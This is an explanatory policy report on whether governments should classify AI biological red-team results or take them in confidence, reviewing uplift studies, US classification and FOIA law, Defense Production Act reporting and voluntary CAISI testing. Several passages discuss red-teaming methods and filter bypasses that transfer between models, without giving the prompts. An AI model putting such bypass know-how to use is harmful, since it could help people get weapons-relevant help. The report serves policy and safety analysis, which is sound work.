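# Confidential reporting of AI biological red-team results to governments as an alternative to classification

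## What a biological red-team finds, and how governments can keep it secret

Biological red-teaming means probing an AI model to learn how far it could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models do this before release, and several also bring in outside specialists. The results help determine whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Officials who have to prepare for an attack have good reason to want the results, but they would also be useful to an attacker, because a detailed record of what a model can do for a weapon-maker also shows how to get that help.

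Governments have two main ways to keep biological red-team results from the public. They can classify the results as national security secrets, which only vetted people may see and which are a crime to disclose without authorization. Or they can receive the results in confidence, which means that a company gives unclassified results to an agency that has a legal duty to keep them from the public. Since 2023, the US federal government, several US states and the European Union have each tried some form of confidential reporting. Whether it can replace classification depends first on what the results contain and what classification law covers.

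### What the testers measure

The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that let testers compare a model's score with an expert's. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model reached 43.8% accuracy, while virologists answering within their own specialties reached 22.1%. Newer models do better. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, spent a week in April 2026 testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored above every human expert on its question-and-answer tests. The filters that normally block biological content were off, so SecureBio could measure the models' knowledge separately from what an ordinary customer could get from them.

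Specialists also question models at length and without a script, looking for help that a fixed test would miss. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio combined four knowledge benchmarks with open-ended manual exploration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the public document that accompanies a model's release) lists expert red-teaming alongside two trials with human participants and a set of automated tests. Expert probing produces a judgment backed by transcripts, but that judgment is hard to compare across models because no two sessions run the same way.

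Neither method shows whether a person could act on the model's advice. Researchers test that with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. The largest public one in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no meaningful difference, but so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected one. The researchers afterwards pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that a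 model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Models of 2025 thus helped greatly with reasoning on paper but only modestly with work at the bench, where manual skill matters and where Hong and colleagues observed that the models often proposed the wrong materials.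 Much stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so the results are better read as a record of 2025 than as a measure of what is on sale now.

Developers' own trials tend to be much smaller. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer gave novices five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with help from either its new model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. The developer concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but concedes that the sample was small, that one outlier distorted it and that the study is not statistically significant. The data do not support that conclusion, because a trial this small could miss a real effect. Small trials still influence decisions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published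 studies, records a 2.53-fold uplift in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues count that trial among the reasons why Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards.

The evidence is thin partly because researchers risk breaking the law. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, a researcher who tested whether a model helps people make an actual weapon, or who published the results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use "benign proxy tasks", similar but harmless procedures, and must then argue about how much these reveal about making a real weapon. Some of the relevant data is already classified, particularly on states' use of AI. Developers have a reason to withhold the rest because it may be an information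 hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The review found that developers report their biological results in varying detail or not at all. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has over- or underestimated the danger.

### Four layers of one result

Developers who withhold a result rarely need to withhold all of it, because a result has four layers, and some are much more dangerous to publish than others.

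Companies already publish the overall conclusion, which is the developer's judgment of what the model can do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but that it falls short of replacing rare expert talent. Nobody can learn biology from such a conclusion, but an attacker can use it to choose which model to try to misuse.

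A red-team's conclusion rests on its scores and methods. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, list what a reader needs in order to check a benchmark result, including the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the human baseline and the statistical uncertainty. Readers need to know about the safeguards because a developer can make a model look harmless by testing it only with its filters on. Most of this is ordinary scientific reporting, but some details are sensitive, such as a breakdown by task, which shows where a model helps most, and the sample question and answer that the standard also calls for. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and printing a statement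 from that party instead.

The transcripts record what the model wrote. If testers drew out hazardous advice, the transcripts contain it, and no added context makes them safe to circulate. The last layer describes how safeguards failed, for example when a certain form of request got past a filter. This information becomes much less useful to an attacker once the developer fixes the flaw, unless the same method works on another company's model.

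An invented example shows how the layers fit together. A developer recruits 100 people without laboratory training and sets them a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Of the 50 who use the internet and the developer's new model, 20 succeed (40%). Of the 50 who use the internet alone, 10 succeed (20%). In separate sessions, the developer's experts ask the model about the dangerous procedure itself.

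| Layer | Content in the invented finding |
|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | The model gives novices meaningful help with a step relevant to weapons, and the company should release it only with added safeguards |
| Scores and methods | 40% against 20%, fifty people per group, the choice of task, the time limit, the model version, and the parts of the task where the model helped most |
| Transcripts | The participants' chats, which are mostly harmless, and the experts' sessions, in which the model gave usable advice on the dangerous procedure |
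| Safeguard failures | Two ways of phrasing a request that got past the filters, one of which still works |

The headline result is a doubling, but with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 1.04 to 3.8. The real effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost a quadrupling, and an official who receives only the conclusion would not know that.

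### What the United States can classify

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), a presidential order usually called Executive Order 13526, sets the rules for classification in the United States. The power to classify information in the first instance belongs only to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing. They choose among three levels according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A reader must have a favorable decision on eligibility, commonly called a clearance, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The reader must also need the particular information for an authorized government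 task, a condition known as need to know.

Biological red-team results easily fall within the order's eligible topics, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and if the classified portion is small, they should move it to a classified addendum whenever practicable. They could therefore classify the transcripts of the invented finding and leave its conclusion unclassified. They may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the order's standards. That could matter for a model that contributes by assembling published science.

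Subject matter, however, is only one of four conditions for classification, all of which must be met. The information must fall under a listed topic, and an authorized person must decide to classify it and be able to identify or describe the damage from a leak. The fourth condition, which is decisive for AI companies, is that the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or [...] under the control of" the US government.

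The invented finding fails this test. A private company paid for the trial and ran it on its own model with its own staff. No agency commissioned the trial or owns or controls the data. Officials therefore cannot classify the results under the order, however dangerous the transcripts may be, and classification does not prevent the company from publishing them.

The ways around this all involve the government in producing or holding the information. If an agency pays for the trial, the results are produced for the government. A contractor or grantee who believes that such results need classification must protect them and send them promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials can also do the testing themselves. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop "a classified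 benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The order does not mention biology, but a biological counterpart would work the same way, because the government would produce the scores from the start.

The harder case is a copy that a company gives the government. Executive Order 13526 does not define "control", so an agency could argue that a report in its files is under its control. It could certainly classify an analysis its own staff wrote from that report. But the company would still have the original, and classifying the copy would mainly bind the officials who read it. The order's sanctions apply to government officers and employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so a company with no such tie would not be subject to them.

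Two statutes do apply to private information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, no matter who produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret when a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. Biology has no equivalent of the nuclear law, and developers do not apply for patents on their test results.

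### Reporting in confidence

Confidential reporting does not depend on who owns the information, which may belong entirely to the company. The company gives it to an agency under a law or an agreement, and the agency must keep it secret. The company's employees need no clearance to discuss their own findings, and the company normally remains free to publish them. State governments can also use confidential reporting, which matters because the President has not given any state official the power to classify information.

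A confidential report is most vulnerable after it reaches the government, because documents in an agency's files are generally government records, which anyone can request under public records laws, subject to exemptions. The federal law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, and the states have their own. Under FOIA, an agency can withhold properly classified information and, if a record's existence is itself classified, can refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. An unclassified report needs another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential business information or the one for material that a separate statute protects from release. A label such as "controlled unclassified information", the federal marking for sensitive unclassified material under the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), does not by itself exempt a report.

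Legislators who want dangerous findings to reach an agency and stay confidential therefore have to write the exemption into the reporting law. Without it, a journalist can request the fictional developer's complete report, including the transcripts and the filter bypass that still works, as soon as an agency receives it. The agency's lawyers would then have to find grounds to refuse in a statute that Congress wrote long before anyone tested an AI model for biological risk.

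## The cases for classifying, for reporting in confidence and for publishing

Most published proposals would split a biological red-team result and send its parts to different readers. In June 2025 more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government met in Washington to discuss AI and biological risk. Several of them wanted "bifurcated pathways", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), with findings made public for democratic accountability and sensitive details shared through protected channels. The dispute is over where to divide the result and who should receive the protected part, which could go to officials with clearances, a civilian agency, an outside scientific reviewer, or nobody beyond the developer. The table shows who, apart from the developer, would read each part of a result under each position.

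| Layer | Classify | Report in confidence | Publish with minimal removals | Report only conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Cleared officials, who may release a summary | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Scores and methods | Cleared officials | The agency | Everyone, except for sensitive details | Nobody |
| Transcripts | Cleared officials | The agency | An independent reviewer | Nobody |
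| Safeguard failures | Cleared officials | The agency, and other developers if the law allows | Everyone, once the developer has fixed the flaw | Nobody |

### Classification

The federal government has gone furthest towards this position, though only for tests that officials run themselves. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to advance classified evaluations of how much AI models could add to chemical and biological threats, while the Commerce Department led voluntary unclassified testing. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, Jill Hruby, then head of the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, called it "unique among federal agencies" in how it combines science with national security work. The White House's classified benchmarks of June 2026, which cover cyber capabilities, also have supporters outside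 government. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments that Rosen and O'Brien gathered from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brianna Rosen counts the benchmarks among the important steps towards managing the security risks of advanced AI systematically.

Neither Hruby nor Rosen argued there that officials should classify a private developer's own biological results, so the case for doing so has to rest on what classification offers in general. That case starts from the scale of the possible harm. If a transcript could help someone cause an epidemic, a single leak might do more harm than wide readership could ever do good, so the government should use the strongest protection it has, with secure storage, vetted readers and the threat of prison for leaks.

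Cleared officials can also compare a finding with intelligence about attackers. Suppose a model doubles novices' success at one laboratory step, as in the invented example, and an intelligence agency knows of a group that is stuck at that step. Together the two facts are an urgent warning, but only someone with access to both would notice. This is a good reason to classify the combined analysis, but a weaker reason to classify the company's report, because cleared officials can read a confidential report that isn't classified and can take it into a secure room.

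The weakest premise in the case for classification is that protecting the government's copy of the results contains the danger. The company's original normally stays outside the classification system, and so does the model. An attacker who can get past the model's safeguards does not need to steal a transcript, because the model can generate a new one.

Classification can also shut out people who could reduce the risk. The June 2026 order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and Rosen points out that it does not settle how much of the government's reasoning will become public. She wants congressional oversight and transparency weighed against security. Her colleague Theo Bearman wants the government to consider chemical and biological capabilities as well. But he objects that the benchmarking has no apparent role for independent evaluators,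 and he doubts that government testers alone can keep pace with new models. Joe O'Brien warns that hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for a crisis, and suggests a reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances. That reserve would help in emergencies, but a developer's routine work on its safeguards would still depend on people outside the corps.

### Reporting in confidence

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to tell approved government bodies what a model can do both with and without its safeguards. Where publication would be dangerous, the company would give its full methods and results to a body such as a government AI safety institute, which would write a summary for the model's public documentation. Officials could also test the company's claims on the version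 without safeguards, under strict security rules.

One advantage of confidential reporting is that a civilian regulator or public health department can receive the results even if few of its staff hold clearances. The company's scientists do not need clearances either, which matters because the industry employs many foreign researchers and US clearances are generally open only to citizens. A legislature can also make the reporting compulsory by ordinary law, even for results that the government does not own.

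Confidential reporting can also be fast. A participant in the 2025 roundtable observed that research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. A developer that reports directly to an agency does not have to wait for a journal or first decide which sentences are safe to print.

Proposals for confidential reporting differ over how widely to share the information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) focuses on governments and AI companies, which it considers best placed to manage the first response to a dangerous capability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would also send biological test methods and results to independent experts, but would reserve certain information about development and deployment for governments. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested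 several tiers of disclosure, with each reader's clearance or legal mandate determining how much detail they receive. Under that design, classification would be one tier, and most information could be shared at the tiers below it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, generally favors public disclosure but accepts a confidential channel for some purposes. It holds that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government can assure them of good information security. This condition is important for biological red-team results because a transcript of hazardous advice is a more attractive target than a trade secret, and sharing it creates a second place from which someone can steal it.

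Even with perfect security, the case for reporting in confidence depends on one agency being able to do the checking that many outside readers would otherwise do, which is harder to guarantee. The company has to be frank, which is much harder to compel by law than filing a report, and the agency has to recognize a weak or misleading report. The California experts give reasons for doubt on both counts. In discussing how companies should report harms after release, they cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. They also note that reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the federal cybersecurity agency an estimated several billion dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that a developer that discloses a risk before it has a remedy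 may face lawsuits or bad publicity, which gives it a strong reason to keep quiet unless it has some protection.

### Publishing with minimal removals

The scientific argument for publication is that a claim is more trustworthy when people with no stake in it can examine the method, repeat the test and find mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers' reports often look like scientific papers but omit basic details of method. Developers also write them on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. Better public evidence would help prevent both too much caution and too little, since an exaggerated finding can keep a useful model from people who need it. Errors matter most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because a developer usually cannot take back a mistaken release.

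Publication also reaches defenders whom no official would have thought to notify, such as hospital planners, makers of laboratory equipment or foreign health ministries. An agency that receives a report in confidence has to guess who could use it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about novices could draw attention to a way of causing harm. They published it anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk and hold back the development of training, access controls and governance.

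Accountability is another reason to publish. The California experts argue that policy should often give priority to public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice technological harms. Published results also expose the agencies to criticism, because if everyone can see that a model greatly helps novices, officials who do nothing about it have to explain why.

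Supporters of publication rely heavily on corporate history. The California experts cite energy companies whose own researchers predicted global warming while the companies' public statements stressed uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues add the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know, but they do not all favor publication over confidential reporting. A regulator with the power to demand internal findings from Merck or the energy companies might have acted sooner without publishing them. Volkswagen is a harder case for relying on an agency, because the company deceived the official tests, and researchers outside government noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on the road. Their independent testing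 of the product exposed the fraud, and published test results can guide such testing but not replace it.

The California experts also draw on computer security, where "security through obscurity" has a poor record and coordinated disclosure of flaws has made systems safer. They would still give the companies that can fix a specific vulnerability notice before anyone publishes it. The analogy suits a failed filter because the developer can repair it, but a transcript of correct hazardous advice stays dangerous even after that repair.

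For that reason, people who publish biological tests usually remove something first. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, leaves out one prompt, which concerned evading screening. The paper concludes that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh the remaining risk, partly because the tasks cover capabilities that the public literature already documents. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) withholds much more. It publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations.

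Both cases show that the details an attacker wants are sometimes the same ones a checker or defender needs. This position assumes that they differ, which is its weakest premise. A prompt on evading screening systems would be especially useful to the people who run them, and a scientist cannot repeat a benchmark from two examples. The more hazardous the finding, the more an editor has to remove, and the harder it is to check the finding independently from the published version.

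A developer that redacts its own results can also call an embarrassing detail an information hazard, and readers who cannot see the detail cannot challenge the claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that such exceptions could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee approve each restriction, normally including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert in the field. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how plausible and serious the harm is, whether redaction would be enough, and when to reconsider the restriction. This would make it harder to withhold details on false grounds, but the restricted material would again be seen only by a small group of trusted readers, which is much of what confidential reporting offers.

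### Reporting only the conclusions

A developer could also keep the hazardous material to itself and share only its conclusions with everyone else. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests an early form of this, in which developers could report when a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and could set those thresholds high to avoid sharing finer detail.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) has since set out a more elaborate scheme. It reflects discussions among the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum, and recommends publishing the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Detailed threat scenarios and methods would go only to trusted networks, which may include government agencies, and specific vulnerabilities only to the few parties who need them to make decisions.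 If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. The Forum would also share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them private, whereas Zhang and colleagues described theirs in a public paper.

The argument for leaving the material with the developer is that every additional copy can leak, and an agency's copy could also be exposed through hacking or public records requests. The developer already has the transcripts, understands them best and is the only party that can fix the model. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals or press for a delay may need to know that a model gives novices meaningful help, but probably does not need to read the model's advice.

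Developers seldom argue that no outsider should ever see the details. The Forum allows even its most restricted information to be given to government agencies when appropriate. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings where doing so creates no information hazard, and to continue supporting tests by trusted biosecurity organizations and government AI institutes. The disagreement is usually over who decides what to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the company will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and this "may include" evaluation results. A company could keep such a promise by sending officials either a full report or a single sentence.

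The weakest premise here is that a decision-maker needs only the conclusion. Bowen and colleagues cite Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, which summarized the weapons testing in one statement: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". A reader cannot tell from this whether Meta tested the model with its safeguards on or off, or how large an effect the test could have detected.

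An experiment by the same researchers shows how much a report can leave out if it says only whether a model crossed a danger threshold. They tested four leading 2024 models on chemistry, using about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate dangerous knowledge and 39 openly hazardous questions to see how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% for knowledge, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the four models would therefore cross a threshold of 60%, but none would cross one of 80%, so a company that reports only "below the threshold" omits the choice of threshold that determined the result. Such a report would also omit how often the models complied with hazardous requests, which was about half the time for GPT-4o but only 10% to 15% for o1. With a 60% threshold, Bowen and colleagues would want stronger safeguards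 on GPT-4o before any release, but might accept o1 as an online service with suitable security. The models are long out of date and the hazardous questions were few, but the problem does not depend on the particular scores.

Bowen and colleagues accept threshold statements as a minimum for the public, with the full results going to a government institute. The public statement then summarizes evidence that someone outside the company has seen. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes intermediate options for how much detail companies could give evaluators about safeguards. At the lowest level, a company lists its safeguards and the kinds of incident it tracks. At the next, it adds information such as how often its filters miss harmful content or block harmless content. At the highest, it may hand over the filters' inner workings.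 The middle level would let an agency question a company's confidence in its filters without receiving everything an attacker would need to defeat them.

According to the Forum, some experts also want more transparency when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to be able to test that claim and there is less hazardous information to protect. But readers will learn to treat a report with little detail as a sign of danger, so withholding detail will itself reveal something about the result.

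### Where the positions part

Classification is worth its drawbacks only if clearances and criminal penalties prevent leaks that an ordinary duty of confidence would not. That depends on how well the company's systems, as well as the government's, protect secrets in practice. The case for publication depends on whether outside scientists can still catch a serious error after an editor has removed the dangerous parts. Publication would then provide a check that no confidential report can, but otherwise readers would mostly have to take the results on trust.

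The competence of officials matters under every arrangement, but most under confidential reporting, where the agency may be the only outside reader. Candor is a problem for all four positions, since the developer usually designs the tests and writes the first account of them. The positions differ in whether they give a company reason to fear a regulator, a court, a competitor or the press.

Employees' ability to speak matters when the company's account is wrong. If a scientist believes that managers have played down a finding, classification reduces the number of people she can legally tell. Confidential reporting can increase it, but only if the law protects such disclosures. The California experts note that many existing whistleblower protections center on violations of law, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

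Methods for getting past one model's safeguards often work on others, so if the first agency to receive a warning doesn't pass it on, other developers remain exposed. But sharing it more widely means more people could leak it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* acknowledges the same trade-off for outside researchers, who make it more likely both that somebody will find a dangerous capability and that somebody will make it public.

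## US federal reporting under the Defense Production Act and after its revocation

For about a year, the US federal government required the largest AI developers to report biological red-team results. It did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. But the requirement came from an executive order, so the next president could end it on his own, and he did in January 2025. The federal arrangements that have replaced it are voluntary, and the newest covers hacking rather than biology.

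### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Adding safeguards such as filters did not take a model outside the definition or exempt its developer from reporting.

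A company may not know whether its model meets a definition based on dangerous abilities until it has tested the model, so the order set temporary reporting thresholds based on computing power. These applied until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models need far less computing power than a general chatbot. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the lower threshold. A chatbot fell under the higher threshold however much biology it had learned, because its training data is mostly ordinary text and computer code.

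Companies above a threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights and how the model performed in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, an interim rule required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The interim rule also covered software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies also had to describe their safety measures. By January 2025, NIST had published only drafts of its guidance on misuse, so companies were probably only ever required to report biological red-team results under the interim rule.

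The rule had large gaps. It applied to tests a company "has conducted", so a developer that ran no biological tests had nothing to report. It did not cover help a model might give a government's weapons program. The order also did not define "results", so a developer could have argued that a one-line conclusion was enough. Commerce could demand "information, reports, or records", a phrase broad enough to cover transcripts and full methods, but its officials would have had to know what to ask for.

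### The Act's confidentiality clause

The Defense Production Act lets the President collect from anyone the information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Section 705(d) protects this information if the President deems it confidential or the company that supplies it asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense", according to the text in FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

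This clause was useful to a developer with a dangerous transcript, since the company had only to ask for secrecy and did not have to prove that its findings were trade secrets. Because Congress wrote the protection into a statute, Commerce could also cite it when refusing a FOIA request. The clause did not stop a company from publishing its own results.

The exception requires a presidential determination, which makes casual release unlikely, but the President does not need the company's consent or any outside body's agreement. The clause has no separate provision for warning other companies. If one developer had reported a way around its filters that also worked on rival models, Commerce would apparently have needed a presidential determination or the developer's permission before telling the rivals.

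### The proposed rule, and what Commerce received

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys defense-related industries and controls sensitive exports, proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have required companies to notify the bureau each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, planned one within six months, or owned a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered red-team results, training activities, security and ownership of the weights, along with anything else that affected a model's safety and reliability or raised national security concerns.

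The proposal improved on the interim arrangement by giving officials a regular occasion to ask about a company's methods. It also dropped the lower threshold for biological-sequence models, so a protein model such as ESM3 would no longer have triggered a report. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most about 15 companies. It accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and never issued a final version.

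In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security later described a pilot survey it had carried out that year. Neither the department nor the companies have published the answers, and the government has not disclosed how many companies replied or whether any reply contained a biological finding.

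Developers may have had few such findings to report. Public estimates put the leading models of 2024 below 10^26 operations, so the thresholds may have exempted the models whose biological tests developers were describing in their system cards. Companies planning larger models would still have had to report, but they would have had no red-team results for models they had not yet trained. The program was also hard to defend when a new administration wanted to end it, because it had produced no public account of its work and its supporters could not point to a danger it had caught.

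### Whether the Act allowed it

Critics argued that the Biden administration had stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the order had turned a law for encouraging production into a tool for regulating technology. The Act's structure partly supports this argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), one of the Act's three remaining titles lets the President put government contracts first, another provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply, and the third contains general provisions, including the power to collect information. If that power exists to support the other two titles, asking whether a chatbot can coach a novice in virology seems to have little to do with its purpose.

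The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces and their suppliers will depend on advanced models, so the government needs to know whether American companies can supply safe and reliable ones. The order similarly tied the reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This justification works well for reporting on computing clusters and the theft of weights, but less well for biological misuse, since a model could be reliable for the Army and still help a terrorist plan a biological attack.

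A better defense of the biological reporting duty rests on the Act's definition of national defense, which Congress has widened to include homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness for disasters. Preparing for a biological attack fits these categories more easily than it fits military production. Commerce also still surveys private industry. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon began surveying about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing for defense, and Newsroom America lists that survey under the Act. The dispute is therefore over how far a survey's subject can be from production, rather than whether the government can compel answers at all. No court settled this before the order was revoked.

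### What lapsed in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which also canceled many of President Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

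The revocation removed Commerce's instruction to collect red-team results, which was the reason for its unfinished rule. The deadlines for much of the order's other work on biology had already passed. The Energy Department, for example, had 270 days to develop tools for testing whether models generate biological threats. The reporting duty was meant to continue indefinitely, so the revocation affected it more. If Commerce had finished its rule, the new administration would normally have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it.

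The revocation did not change the Act. A president could order the same reports again without new legislation, and section 705(d) still protected reports that companies had already made in confidence, because that protection does not depend on the order that prompted the collection.

### Voluntary tests by CAISI

The main federal route for biological results is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with developers. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the new administration's priorities, according to the Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early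 Access to AI Models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on fast innovation without guardrails.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the agreements as covering national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The immediate reason for the expansion, however, was officials' growing alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

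Under an agreement of this kind, CAISI gets access to the model and tests it, whereas the 2023 order required the company to report its own findings. Independent tests are valuable because a company cannot shade results it did not produce. But officials with a few weeks and a limited staff may miss something the developer's own experts found over months, and they may never learn of it unless the agreement requires the company to tell them.

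Section 705(d) does not protect information that a developer volunteers to CAISI, because that information does not come through the Defense Production Act. The company relies on the terms of its agreement and on more general laws, such as FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. CAISI's own test results are the government's work, so officials might be able to classify them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. The 2026 agreements cover some of those companies, but developers can still decline to sign, and the voluntary arrangement has no penalty for declining.

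### The cyber review under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that created the classified cyber benchmarks, adds another voluntary review. Officials use the benchmarks to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and President Trump declined to sign it because he worried it would slow innovation. The final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

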